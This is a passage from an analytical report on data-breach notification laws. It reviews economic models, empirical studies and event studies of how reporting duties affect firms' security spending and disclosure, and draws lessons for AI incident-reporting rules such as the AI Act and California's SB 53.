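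1. Each firm chooses its security spending, which lowers its chance of a breach along the same kind of curve as in the worked example. A breach at one firm can spread to the other.
2. A breached firm notices the breach 80% of the time. Laube and Böhme call this optimistic, since it matches the best intrusion-detection systems in a test from 1999.
3. A firm that notices a breach decides whether to report it. Reporting costs the firm money but lets the authority warn the other firm, which makes breaches less likely to spread.
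4. The regulator audits some of the firms that haven't reported. Audits find every breach, and a firm with an unreported one pays both a fine and the notice cost.

Even a large fine won't make firms report if there are no audits, because they will never have to pay it. Firms report once the audit rate reaches N/(N + F), where N is the cost of giving notice and F is the fine. The €90 million figure above comes from this formula.

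An auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the firm hid it or failed to detect it, and the regulator in the model imposes the same fine either way. At the audit rate where the law works as intended, firms report every breach they notice, so all the fines fall on firms that didn't know they had been breached. Kaplow and Shavell found the same oddity when they allowed for examinations that sometimes wrongly find people guilty. Everyone who is guilty confesses, so the only people punished for false reports are innocent.

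This makes the sanction hard to set. A low fine requires many audits, while a high one requires few but falls heavily on firms that did not know they had been breached. Laube and Böhme illustrate the problem with Germany, which had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012. If the fine equals the cost of notification, the regulator has to audit half of those firms, or 40,000, in each period. A fine nine times that cost would reduce the number to 8,000. Few companies develop the most capable AI models, so the number of audits would be a smaller obstacle there. Finding auditors who could spot an incident that the developer had missed would be harder.

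In the model, if audits go far beyond the necessary rate, firms spend more on security than the avoided breaches are worth. Audits do the most good where breaches spread very easily. Without audits, firms there may spend nothing on security, because their own precautions can't protect them from breaches that spread from careless firms. Laube and Böhme find that mandatory reporting lowers total costs only if breaches spread easily, reporting is cheap, firms are good at noticing breaches and the authority gives useful warnings. They add that no empirical evidence supports optimism about the warnings.

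The pessimistic conclusion is partly due to what the workshop version counts as a cost. It includes firms' costs but not customers' losses. It also treats fines as a loss to society, although the state receives the money and can spend it on something else, which is why Kaplow and Shavell count fines as costless. Correcting either point would make reporting laws look better, but including the cost of audits, which the model also omits, would make them look worse.

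In a 2010 model by Romanosky and colleagues, which Laube and Böhme summarise, disclosure raises firms' costs but can lower the combined costs of firms and customers, because customers who know about a breach can limit their own losses. Laube and Böhme have shown that a fine can be set too high or too low, but not that mandatory reporting usually does more harm than good.

### Prevention or detection

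Unlike the previous model, the one in Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, also from 2015, lets firms choose how well they detect breaches. Each firm divides its budget between production, prevention and detection. An undetected breach costs half the budget, because the intruder has time to spread through the network. A detected one costs 0.9% of the budget, plus another 1.1% if the firm has to report it. The authority passes on what it learns, which makes every firm's security spending more effective. When reporting is mandatory, the regulator audits every firm, so all of them comply.

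Without a reporting duty, firms in the model put 1.3% of their budgets into prevention and 15.1% into detection. When the authority's advice is just useful enough to justify a duty backed by a fine of 1% of the budget, they put 15.5% into prevention and 0.9% into detection. Firms switch because reporting more than doubles the cost of a detected breach. Without the duty, a firm could tolerate frequent breaches as long as it caught many of them early, but the duty makes even those breaches expensive, so the firm tries harder to prevent them.

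The model's formulas imply that the yearly chance of a breach falls from 93% to 42%, and that the share of breaches that firms notice falls from 56% to about 5%. In the model, the duty makes firms more secure, but they would have very little to report. The regulator would learn about most breaches from its own audits, though no real authority audits every firm every year.

A higher fine pushes spending on detection back up, because a firm must also pay the fine for breaches it failed to detect, but it has no effect on prevention. The effect on detection is small at the values Laube and Böhme chose. A fine of 5% of the budget raises detection spending to only about 2% of the budget, and the fine would have to reach roughly two-thirds of the budget before firms spent more on detection than on prevention. Compared with what would be best for both firms together, each spends too little on prevention,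 because it ignores how much its experience helps the other, and too much on detection, partly because it fears the fine.

In this model, firms respond to better advice from the authority by spending less on security, so the chance of a breach stays at 42%. Firms get the same security for less money, but this result casts doubt on whether sharing lessons will by itself reduce incidents. It also means that a fall in security spending after a reporting law wouldn't prove that security had got worse.

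The exact figures are sensitive to the model's assumptions. Laube and Böhme assume that money spent on detection is slightly more productive than money spent on prevention, with values of 250 and 200 in their formulas. If the detection value were 300, firms with a duty to report would spend about twice as much on detection as on prevention, even with the low fine. The duty would still move some money towards prevention. Firms in the model look for intruders mainly because undetected breaches are costly, and Laube and Böhme acknowledge that they found no empirical studies to support the cost they assign to those breaches.

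### The incentive not to look

Both of Laube and Böhme's models assume that auditors find every breach, including those the firm missed, so a firm gains no advantage from missing incidents. In the worked example with a €90 million fine, a missed incident has a 10% chance of costing the firm €100 million in fine and notice cost. That averages €10 million, exactly what a report costs. A firm that notices only half of its incidents would then face the same €20 million cost per incident as a firm that notices them all, and would accept a 5% chance of an incident rather than 6.7%.

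Real auditors depend heavily on a firm's own records. If the firm keeps few logs, auditors may have nothing to find, and the firm again benefits from not knowing. The legal scholar Arlen (1994) identified this problem in the law on crimes by companies' employees, in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Monitoring deters some employees from breaking the law, which reduces the company's expected fines, but it also uncovers more of the offences that still happen, for which the company is then fined.

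*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which monitoring raises a company's expected fines because it increases detection more than it reduces offences. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. The company won't monitor however large the fine is, because its expected fines are always 50% higher if it does.

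This can happen even if the company doesn't report itself. A securities firm that records its brokers' calls to catch fraud creates evidence that prosecutors can demand. An AI developer that records everything its agents do is in a similar position.

The worked example has the same problem. A firm that finds and reports half of its incidents has an expected cost of €2.1 million a year, made up of €1.1 million for security and €1 million in losses. If it could find all of them with free monitoring, its total would rise to €2.4 million, because it would pay the notice cost twice as often. Monitoring would be worthwhile only if catching incidents early cut the firm's own average loss from €10 million to less than €5 million. Many firms have good reason to expect such savings from catching an ordinary intrusion early, because intrusions get more expensive the longer they last. The savings are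 smaller when the damage falls mainly on other people.

Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend on whether the company monitored for offences. Suppose it pays a fine of twice the cost of monitoring, but only if it failed to monitor properly. In the example with five offences, a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay one fine, so it saves money by monitoring. But if monitoring frees the company from all liability, it no longer bears the cost of the harm and has too little reason to prevent offences in other ways.

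They therefore recommend a combination in which a company that monitors, investigates and reports would still pay for the harm, and one that doesn't would pay considerably more. The basic penalty would equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. For an incident that did €90 million of harm to others and had a 50% chance of being detected, it would be €180 million. This is much harsher than promising no penalty to firms that report honestly, and it preserves the incentive to prevent incidents, which such a promise would remove.

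The recommendation requires officials and courts to decide how much monitoring is enough. Companies will monitor too little if the standard is too low and waste money if it is too high. Arlen and Kraakman think even a badly drafted duty to monitor is generally better than liability that gives companies a reason not to. They expect courts to judge equipment such as cameras and tape recorders more easily than human effort. Similarly, an inspector could easily confirm that an AI developer logs what its agents do, but would find it much harder to tell whether anyone reads the logs carefully.

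## Studies of places with and without breach-notification laws

American breach-notification laws appear to have reduced reports of identity theft by around 6%, but the evidence that they made firms more secure is much weaker. Researchers have investigated both questions mainly by comparing places that had a law with places that didn't yet have one. They could do this because the state laws took effect at different times, from 2003 in California to 2018 in Alabama.

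### How the comparison works

After a state passes a breach-notification law, identity theft can fall for unrelated reasons, such as banks improving their fraud checks that year. Researchers can use states without a law to estimate roughly what would have happened anyway.

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) illustrates the difference-in-differences method with Colorado, which adopted a law in 2006, and New Mexico, which had none until 2017. From 2006 to 2007, identity-theft reports fell in Colorado from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people and rose in New Mexico from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado's rate would otherwise have risen by the same 4.5, its fall of 3.5 means that the law prevented 8 reports per 100,000 people.

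A difference between two states could be a coincidence, so researchers compare many states. Breach-notification laws took effect in eight states in 2005, in 19 in 2006 and in 17 over the next three years. An unrelated event is unlikely to have affected the same states on the same schedule.

Comparing states with and without breach-notification laws is fair only if the timing of the laws didn't depend on trends in identity theft. If states tended to pass laws when identity theft was at a peak, the fall that followed would look like an effect of the law. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti looked for such a pattern in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* and found none. States with more identity theft didn't adopt laws earlier, and their legislatures didn't act faster. Bills took between about two and a half and thirty months from filing to take effect.

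Chance played a large part in California too. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the bill there, attributed its passage to "a spelling error, an afterthought" and several other accidents. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) recounts one of them, in which hackers broke into a state data centre that held information about the legislators, and its managers took two months to disclose the breach. The bill then passed with no votes against.

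State borders are a bigger problem for comparisons between states than the laws' dates are. A breach law protects a state's residents wherever the firm is, so a company in Oregon with customers in California had to comply with California's law from 2003. A national firm is unlikely to give Californians better security than its other customers. If such firms improved security everywhere in 2003, later state laws would have had less effect, and comparing states would understate the laws' combined effect. Breaches at schools, hospitals and state agencies usually affect the residents of one state, so these organizations can still be compared across states.

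The GDPR is harder to study this way because it began to apply in every EU country on the same day, although a few already had breach-notification laws of their own.

### From no effect to 6%

The best-known estimate changed considerably before publication. In a first draft presented at a workshop, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) used complaints that identity-theft victims made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, from 2002 to 2006. They found no statistically significant effect. Their main estimate was a fall of 0.03 complaints per 100,000 people per half-year, against an average of about 30. Their published article (2011) reports a reduction of 6.1%.

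A manuscript close to the published version, with an estimate of 5.7%, adds the years 2007 to 2009 to the data used in the 2008 draft. Over those years, the number of states with laws rose from 28 to 45. The manuscript leaves out Washington, D.C., and no longer adjusts for each state's economic output or for the number of businesses opening and closing. It also focuses on percentage changes in the number of reports rather than changes in the rate per 100,000 people. Using percentages made little difference in the 2008 draft, so the extra years and states with laws probably matter most.

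The result looks more convincing in percentage terms, where it is significant at the 1% level, meaning that chance would produce so large an estimate less than once in a hundred times if the laws did nothing. The margin of error runs from a fall of 1.7% to one of 9.8%. Measured as a rate per 100,000 people, the estimated fall is about 4% and significant only at the 10% level. Nearly all of the effect comes from the more urban states.

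Romanosky and colleagues estimate a fall of 3.1% a year after adoption and 2.4% after eighteen months. These figures are too close together to show that the effect faded. The researchers nonetheless see some evidence that it was brief, as it was clearest after a year, and they suggest that people took precautions for a while and then got used to the notices. That would mean the effect came from customers rather than firms, because a firm that has installed better security has little reason to remove it.

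The article's abstract describes the 6.1% as a reduction in identity theft "caused by data breaches". The manuscript, however, measures all reported identity theft, including thefts that began with a lost wallet or a dishonest relative. Where investigators or victims knew the source, breaches and other failures at firms accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of cases. If the whole reduction came from those cases, they would have fallen by around 20%. That would be a large effect for a law that mostly required firms to send letters to customers, which makes an independent check on firms' security more important.

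### Notice to regulators

Kesari extends the FTC data to 2020 and examines which parts of the laws made a difference. Using synthetic control, Kesari compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, rather than with a single neighbour such as New Mexico. The weights are chosen so that the average's identity-theft rate follows the state's as closely as possible before the change. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect, which Kesari averages across states.

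| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to tell the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to tell a state regulator as well | −9.6% |
| Duty to tell credit-reporting agencies as well | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for telling the people affected | −9.3% |
| Right for individuals to sue | −3.4% |
| Duty to give notice when thieves take encrypted data along with the key | −11.5% |
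| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The figure for regulators matters most for AI, because both the AI Act and California's SB 53 rely on reports to an authority. A state attorney general who learns of a breach can investigate, seek a court order or demand compensation for customers. Uber paid $148 million to settle one such case brought jointly by several states. Kesari thinks firms may improve their security to avoid this attention, and that regulators may be better than firms at reaching the people affected. The study can't separate these two explanations.

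The study also doesn't test the effect of a confidential report on its own. Every state already required firms to tell the people affected, so the 9.6% estimates the effect of also notifying a regulator. Six of the states, including California, publish the notices on the attorney general's website, which adds publicity. A developer that reports an incident under the AI Act or SB 53 doesn't have to notify customers, and its report isn't posted on a public website.

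The sizes of these reductions are also uncertain. Kesari's summary of the results gives no standard errors, so it is hard to know which differences between provisions could be due to chance. The provisions also overlap. Arizona's law, for instance, requires notice to the credit-reporting agencies and to the attorney general in the same clause, and the analysis does not adjust for other provisions that take effect at the same time. If all six reductions in the table were separate effects, a state with all six provisions would have about 39% fewer identity-theft reports, which is more than the share of identity theft that seems to come from firms. Some of the estimates must therefore reflect the same improvement or be too high.

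The twins are also matched on few data points. The FTC figures are annual and start in 2000, so a state that adopted its law in 2006 has only six earlier figures to match.

Sullivan and Maniff (2016), whose work Kesari summarises, used ordinary regression on data up to 2015 and also found that notice to regulators was associated with less identity theft. Their results for deadlines, encryption rules and exemptions for low-risk breaches had the opposite sign to Kesari's. The finding on regulators deserves more weight than these because it held under both methods, although both studies measure reported identity theft.

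Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws did no better than lenient ones, but this may not contradict Kesari's results. They counted a law as strict if it combined a low threshold for notice, broad coverage and a right to sue. In Kesari's estimates, identity theft is lower under laws with a right to sue but higher under laws with no exemption for low-risk breaches, so a law with both features might well show no difference.

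The increase where firms must announce even low-risk breaches is the oddest result in the table. One explanation Kesari offers is that exempting low-risk breaches rewards good security. To qualify for the exemption, a firm usually has to investigate the breach and show that it is unlikely to harm anyone, which is easier if the firm kept good records and protected the data beforehand. A firm that must notify people regardless of the risk can't avoid it by doing that work.

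Kesari's American results don't show what would happen if the EU raised, as planned, the threshold for telling regulators about a breach. Kesari compares laws that excuse low-risk breaches with laws that excuse none. The GDPR already excuses low-risk breaches, and the EU's plan would widen that exemption.

### What identity theft leaves out

Identity theft is an indirect measure of security. A firm can suffer a serious intrusion without any customer becoming a victim, either because the intruders wanted something else or because they never used the data. Identity theft can also surface months or years after a breach, so some reports made after a law took effect stem from earlier breaches. Most victims never complain to the FTC.

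A more basic difficulty is that customers can reduce identity theft without any help from the firm. Someone who receives a notice can close an account or freeze their credit record, which stops criminals from opening new loans in their name. If enough people do so, thefts fall even though firms are as careless as before. The law has then worked for customers, but not by giving firms an incentive to prevent breaches, which is the effect lawmakers would need to show for AI.

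It is unclear how many people respond to breach notices. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people whom ChoicePoint offered free credit monitoring accepted it, and in an FTC survey 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored a breach notice. Romanosky and colleagues also cite a survey in which 47% said they had used such monitoring services. Even at the low response rates, a drop of 6% is possible, particularly if those who respond are most at risk.

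Notices can also increase the number of reported cases, because people who have just read about identity theft may be more likely to recognise and report it. Romanosky and colleagues tried to adjust for this by counting mentions of identity theft in two newspapers from each state, and their result held. However, newspaper coverage is a rough guide to how people respond to a notice.

### Newer server software

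Murciano-Goroff avoids these problems by studying something firms control, the age of the software that runs their websites. Suppliers regularly release new versions that close security holes, and installing them takes effort. When a browser requests a page, the server's reply often includes its software version. The Internet Archive, a non-profit that stores copies of websites, has kept this information for years, and Murciano-Goroff collected it for more than 200,000 American companies.

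Murciano-Goroff mainly compared firms in California with firms elsewhere, before and after California's law took effect. The sample included only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, and excluded those in states that border California. The firms outside California would therefore have had few Californians in their records and little reason to react to the law.

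Californian firms that used Apache, the most common server software at the time, ran versions 10 to 15 days newer than they otherwise would have. The average version was about a year and a half old, so this was an improvement of 1.7% to 2.7%. At firms with more than 250 employees, the improvement was about a month and a half.

Even this small effect is uncertain. Firms that used Microsoft's server software showed no significant change, although those servers reported only their major version, so the data could have missed many small updates. A synthetic-control check on whole states gave a similar average for Apache, about a quarter of a month, but the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. California was also the only state in the comparison with a law, so anything else that happened to Californian firms in those months could explain the result. The usual margins of error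 tend to be too narrow when only one state has a law.

In Murciano-Goroff's data for 2005 to 2018, a site's odds of a publicly recorded hack in a given year were 18.5% higher when its software was about 2.7 times as old. The paper describes 18.5% as the increase for each extra month, but its calculation uses the logarithm of age. On this relationship, making software 2.7% newer would reduce the odds of a hack by less than half a percent, and even the large firms' improvement would reduce them by only one or two percent. A fall of around 20% in identity theft from breaches therefore can't have come from web servers alone.

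Firms may have improved their security in ways that can't be seen from their web servers. According to Murciano-Goroff, Miller and Tucker (2011) found that hospitals in states with breach laws encrypted more of their patient data. Many of those laws exempt encrypted data from notice, which gave hospitals a specific reason to encrypt. Encryption would reduce identity theft, because it makes stolen data useless, but not the number of intrusions.

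The timing probably also made a large effect harder to find. In 2003, florists and restaurants had not yet seen any business suffer from sending a notice. ChoicePoint's announcement, which showed firms how expensive a notice could be, came in February 2005, after most of the post-law period had passed.

### Counting breaches

In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler compared states as they introduced these laws between 2003 and 2018, and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. According to Kesari, they also found no effect on identity theft.

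The null result for breaches is hard to interpret because the laws change what gets counted. *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* (Vaaler, 2023) explains that the counts come from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. This public database began only in 2005 and depends on breaches becoming known. Firms could keep breaches secret until a law required them to disclose them. If a law prevented a fifth of all breaches but revealed an equal number that would have stayed hidden, the total would not change. Romanosky and colleagues decided against using breach counts for this reason.

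Greenwood and Vaaler may still be right that the laws prevented few breaches. Vaaler suggests that some firms accept the risk and buy insurance instead of improving their security. An insured firm passes much of the cost of notification to its insurer, and that cost then gives the firm a reason to improve security only if the insurer charges careless firms more.

### Whether customers leave

The reputational argument assumes that customers punish a firm after it announces a breach. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this assumption on Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain. In 2014 criminals stole the details of 56 million payment cards from its tills. Home Depot apparently learned of the theft when the journalist Brian Krebs revealed it on 2 September.

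The breach affected all of Home Depot's stores, so Hydari and colleagues couldn't compare affected stores with unaffected ones. Instead, they compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, within three miles to 114 that didn't. Customers could easily switch if there was a Lowe's nearby, but mostly couldn't otherwise. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's.

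Hydari and colleagues estimated a difference of zero over 20 weeks of debit-card sales, about half of them after the news. The estimate stayed close to zero when they changed the three-mile limit or looked separately at stores with high and low sales. Home Depot had warned investors about lawsuits and repair costs but not about losing customers.

The sales figures are noisy, however, and can't rule out a loss of as much as 16%. The number of visits is a more precise measure and makes a loss of more than about 5% unlikely. The method would also miss any fall that was the same at both kinds of store, for example if people everywhere postponed a new kitchen. Ten weeks may be too short to detect a loss of customers who leave gradually.

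Hydari and colleagues conclude that breach laws may be ineffective because the laws are supposed to work by making companies fear losing customers. The study covers only one retailer, which is too little evidence for such a general conclusion. It also compares stores rather than laws, and news of the breach came from a journalist rather than a legal notice. Lost sales are also only part of what a notice costs a company.

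Research by Janakiraman and colleagues (2018), which Hydari and colleagues review, weakens the assumption that customers leave in large numbers after a breach. In the study, a retailer suffered a breach in only one of its sales channels. Customers of that channel spent less for a time, but many moved to the retailer's other channel.

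## What breaches cost firms, and how firms respond

When a large listed company announces that hackers have taken personal data, its shares typically fall by about 1% or less. For the biggest companies, that is still hundreds of millions of dollars, which could justify a larger security budget even if few customers leave, as at Home Depot. Security chiefs say notification laws changed what their companies spent money on. Much of that money went on encryption, though, because companies don't have to announce the loss of encrypted data. Companies have also found cheaper ways to limit the damage, such as announcing a breach on a busy news day or keeping the worst attacks quiet.

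### How an event study works

A company's shares may fall on the day it announces a breach simply because the whole market fell. An event study estimates how the shares would have moved without the announcement and treats the difference as the announcement's effect.

Researchers use the months before the announcement to calculate how closely the shares usually follow the market. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example is listed, and its shares normally move by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. On the day it announces the breach, the market rises by 0.5% and the shop's shares fall by 2%. They would normally have risen by 0.6%, so the abnormal return is −2.6%. Researchers usually add up abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early and investors may need time to judge it.

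One company's figure is unreliable because other news, such as a disappointing sales forecast, might have come out on the same day. Across a hundred companies, unrelated good and bad news largely cancels out, unless companies time their announcements to suit themselves.

An event study can't by itself separate the notice cost from the other costs of a breach. Part of the fall in share price reflects repairs that investors expect the company to pay for, and it would have had to make those repairs even if it had told nobody. Only the rest of the fall gives the company an extra reason to prevent breaches.

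### How far shares fall

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, studied attacks in which outsiders broke into American listed companies and took personal data. Their presentation of the results lists 307 attacks on 224 companies between 2005 and 2017, with share-price reactions for 165 of the attacks. State laws required companies to tell the people affected, so the sample should be less distorted than most by companies announcing only what suits them.

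*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) looked for the attacks that such samples miss. It compared attacks from 2010 to 2015 that companies disclosed immediately with attacks they withheld from investors until an outsider discovered them.

| Study | What investors learned | Average fall in three days | Average fall in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiya and colleagues | Hackers took personal data | 0.84% | not given |
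| Kamiya and colleagues | Hackers took financial data, such as card numbers | 1.09% | not given |
| Amir and colleagues | An attack that the company disclosed immediately | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Amir and colleagues | An attack that the company had withheld | 1.5% | 3.56% |

Many shares move by 1% on an ordinary day, but 1% of a large company's value is a lot of money. *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (2018), an earlier draft by Kamiya and colleagues, puts the average loss at $495 million, because the attacked companies were worth about $59 billion on average. If such a company expected one attack every twenty years, the fall in its value when attacks were announced would cost it an average of about $25 million a year. A security measure that halved the risk would be worth about $12 million a year, not counting any other benefits. For a company worth $500 million,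 the same percentage loss and attack rate would justify spending only about $100,000 a year on the measure, which might pay for one more engineer.

Other estimates of the fall vary widely. *Strategic news bundling and privacy breach disclosures* finds an average of only 0.27% for breaches from 2005 to 2014. The trade publication Power Systems Design reports a study by Motoki and Pinto of only 62 breaches. The study's largest estimate is that breaches after the GDPR took effect cost companies under stricter data-protection rules 5.3% in five days, compared with companies outside those rules.

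The kind of data matters too. When hackers took medical records, e-mails or other non-financial data, the average fall in Kamiya and colleagues' study was 0.23%, which could easily be chance. The gap between these breaches and those of financial data was not statistically significant over three days, but it became significant after adjusting for differences between the companies. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) also found worse reactions at companies that the public expects to protect privacy. Investors care about what a breach will cost the company, and a leak of medical records can hurt patients badly without costing the company much. The notice cost may therefore be lowest in some of the cases where the external cost is high.

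### Where the loss comes from

Repairs, lawsuits and fines explain little of the fall in firms' market value after an attack. In 21 attacks where these costs are known, Kamiya and colleagues find that they leave about 93% of the lost value unexplained, which the paper interprets as damage to reputation. The figure for a larger group of 75 attacks is 99%, but it counts unknown costs as zero. Both groups include only attacks after which the firm's shares fell, so they overstate the typical loss. Even among the 75, the median loss was $259 million, far below the mean of $1.4 billion.

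Known legal penalties for these attacks totaled $613 million, while known penalties from regulators totaled only $2 million. Investors and courts imposed far more of the cost of these announcements than regulators did. An AI developer whose incident report stayed confidential would avoid most of the costs that investors and courts impose.

Breach announcements also hurt the attacked company's competitors. Shares in other companies in its industry fell by an average of 0.37% over three days, presumably because investors concluded that those companies were vulnerable too. Companies in an industry therefore have an interest in each other's security, but a careless company still ignores the losses its breach causes rivals.

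There is weak evidence that investors distinguish between careful and careless companies. Shares in attacked companies whose boards had paid explicit attention to risk management fell four percentage points less than shares in the others. Among the few dozen attacks with known dates, shares fell further when the company had taken longer to discover the attack, but a longer delay in reporting it made no clear difference. If these results are right, investors give companies a reason to detect attacks quickly but little reason to report them quickly.

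### What changes after an attack

In late 2013, hackers stole data on about 70 million customers of Target, an American retailer. On the day Target acknowledged the breach, its shares fell by 2.2%, reducing its market value by $890 million. It announced $100 million of improvements to its systems and later reported $292 million in expenses related to the breach.

Kamiya and colleagues (2021) tested whether other companies react similarly by comparing companies that lost financial data in an attack with similar companies that weren't attacked, over the three years before and after. After an attack, a company's board was 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk explicitly. Bonuses' share of the chief executive's pay fell by five percentage points, and companies replaced some stock options with restricted shares, which reward risk-taking less. The researchers also report that attacked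 companies strengthened their information technology. Sales growth slowed by about three percentage points, mainly at large companies and retailers, which is a less reassuring result than Home Depot's.

These changes may have little to do with notification. A board that has just learned of a serious intrusion has reason to improve security whether or not anybody else knows. The economic argument for reporting laws also depends on companies improving security before a breach, because they fear having to announce one.

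Two studies of state laws come closer to testing that. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, argue that the laws reduce shareholders' risk by encouraging managers to take real steps against cyberattacks. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* finds that companies under stricter laws, or at higher risk of a breach, invested more in security. The result for stricter laws is more useful, since companies that fear attacks would spend more anyway.

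### Choosing the day

Companies can reduce the cost of a breach announcement without improving security. Foerderer and Schuetz found that some companies announce breaches when journalists are likely to be busy with other big stories. Schuetz estimates in *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022) that this timing cuts the median loss in market value from $347 million to $85 million.

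Firms can also publish good news on the day they disclose a breach. In *Strategic news bundling*, each positive news report beyond a company's usual number raised its return by 0.47%, more than offsetting the average loss of 0.27%. The paper also finds that disclosure laws made the loss larger even when companies did this. Kamiya and colleagues found no clear difference between attacks covered by a state law and others, but they had few attacks to compare.

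Both tactics require some choice about when to announce. A fixed deadline for telling the public would restrict that choice, which may be one reason identity theft fell further in states that set one. The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for telling customers, so a company may still be able to wait a day or two for a bigger news story.

### Attacks that companies withhold

If companies disclose mild attacks and hide serious ones, most event studies understate what a serious breach would cost. Amir and colleagues found signs that companies do this. The attacks that companies had withheld cost them about five times as much in the month after discovery as the disclosed ones did, and were more severe on an index that combines the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach.

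Part of the larger fall may be investors punishing the company for secrecy. But the comparison covers only hidden attacks that later came out, and an attack that stays hidden costs the company nothing on the stock market. Even if secrecy explained the entire difference between 0.72% and 3.56%, staying silent would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery was below about 20%.

Amir and colleagues estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think it at least 40% likely that there has been one. They inferred this figure by fitting a model of managers' behaviour to share prices, since nobody recorded what investors suspected. The companies that kept quiet had fewer analysts following them and weaker corporate governance. Companies usually justify silence by saying that the attack did no material damage, but Amir and colleagues suspect that they really want to avoid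 the lawsuits that almost always follow disclosure.

A company can keep an attack from investors without breaking a notification law. Some of the attacks in the study involved no personal data, and American securities guidelines asked companies to disclose only attacks that materially damaged their business. Managers had to judge which attacks met that threshold, and some profited from this discretion. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were more likely to trade on their knowledge of an attack when the reporting threshold depended on their own discretion than when a state law clearly required them to report it. The thresholds in AI laws, such as California's "materially increased catastrophic risk", also leave developers considerable discretion.

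Managers may still withhold bad news when the law requires them to report breaches. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, compared companies as states adopted these laws at different times and found that the laws raised the risk of a stock-price crash. Such crashes can happen when managers hold back bad news until they can't hide it any longer and it all comes out at once. Obaydin and colleagues think managers do this to avoid an overreaction when they have to announce a breach. The effect was stronger where managers had more incentive or ability to hoard bad news.

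Share prices don't show what bad news the managers were withholding. It may have been poor sales or a failed product rather than a breach, so the study is better evidence that notification laws have a side effect on investors than that companies break them. The study may also be compatible with Ashraf and Sunder's finding that the laws lower shareholders' risk. Better security could make a company's shares safer in most years, while withholding bad news makes a rare collapse more likely.

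### What security chiefs say

In December 2007 the Samuelson Clinic, a law and technology clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, released a study of how breach-notification laws affected companies. The study combined a literature review with in-depth interviews with several chief information security officers, according to *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007), a notice from TRUST, one of the study's funders. The interviews covered how organisations decide what to spend on security and how they had responded to the laws.

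*The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) gives more detail on two-hour interviews that Berkeley researchers held with nine such officers in 2008 and 2009. The officers worked for large organisations, including a bank or similar financial company, a telecommunications provider, a health insurer and a drug company. The interviewers didn't ask specifically about notification laws, but five of the nine named these laws as a substantial influence on their security practices.

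The clearest change was greater use of encryption. One healthcare organisation encrypted 40,000 laptops in a very short time because of the notification laws, and a telecommunications company began to require encryption on all its computers. An officer at a healthcare organisation described the new approach as "If it moves, encrypt it". Before the laws, this officer's team had been improving its ability to stop increasingly sophisticated attacks on the network. The laws shifted investment away from that work and into encryption, with little thought about whether anyone used the data.

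Encrypting laptops was a sensible response to the law, but it does little to stop an intruder who gets into the network. Thaw thinks security officers left to their own judgement would have spread the money over several threats. The exemption for encrypted data didn't guarantee good encryption either, because the laws didn't define encryption. Thaw points out that the flawed encryption in Microsoft Office 2003 would probably have qualified, although an attacker with two versions of the same file could break it easily. A reporting law encourages firms to do whatever keeps an incident off the list of reportable events, so the wording of that list can matter as much as the cost of giving notice.

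Interviews probably overstate how much a law improves security. Security chiefs can use a law that worries senior managers to get money for projects, which gives them a reason to describe the law as important. Thaw's interviewees complained that vague legal standards made it hard to justify requests for more resources, which suggests that a clear duty was useful to them. They may also have credited the law with projects they would have carried out anyway. The interviews covered nine large organisations, several of them in healthcare, so we can learn little from them about a typical company.

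The officer's account of the 40,000 laptops is stronger evidence than the officers' general opinions, because it describes a specific action and the exemption explains why the organisation took it. In the Netherlands, the managers and experts whom Nieuwesteeg interviewed for *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws* also expected notification to increase investment in security. Those interviews took place before the GDPR, so they record only what the interviewees expected of a European duty.

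### Why rising notification counts are ambiguous

DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports an average of 443 data-breach notifications a day under the GDPR in the year to 27 January 2026, up 22% from 363 the year before. That is roughly 160,000 a year across the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. DLA Piper had to extrapolate because some countries publish no figures and many supplied data for only part of the year.

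The survey first links the increase to malicious cyberattacks, but later says the cause isn't clear and suggests that media coverage and new EU reporting laws may have made companies more aware of their duties. The first explanation implies that security got worse or attackers became more active, while the second implies only that companies complied better.

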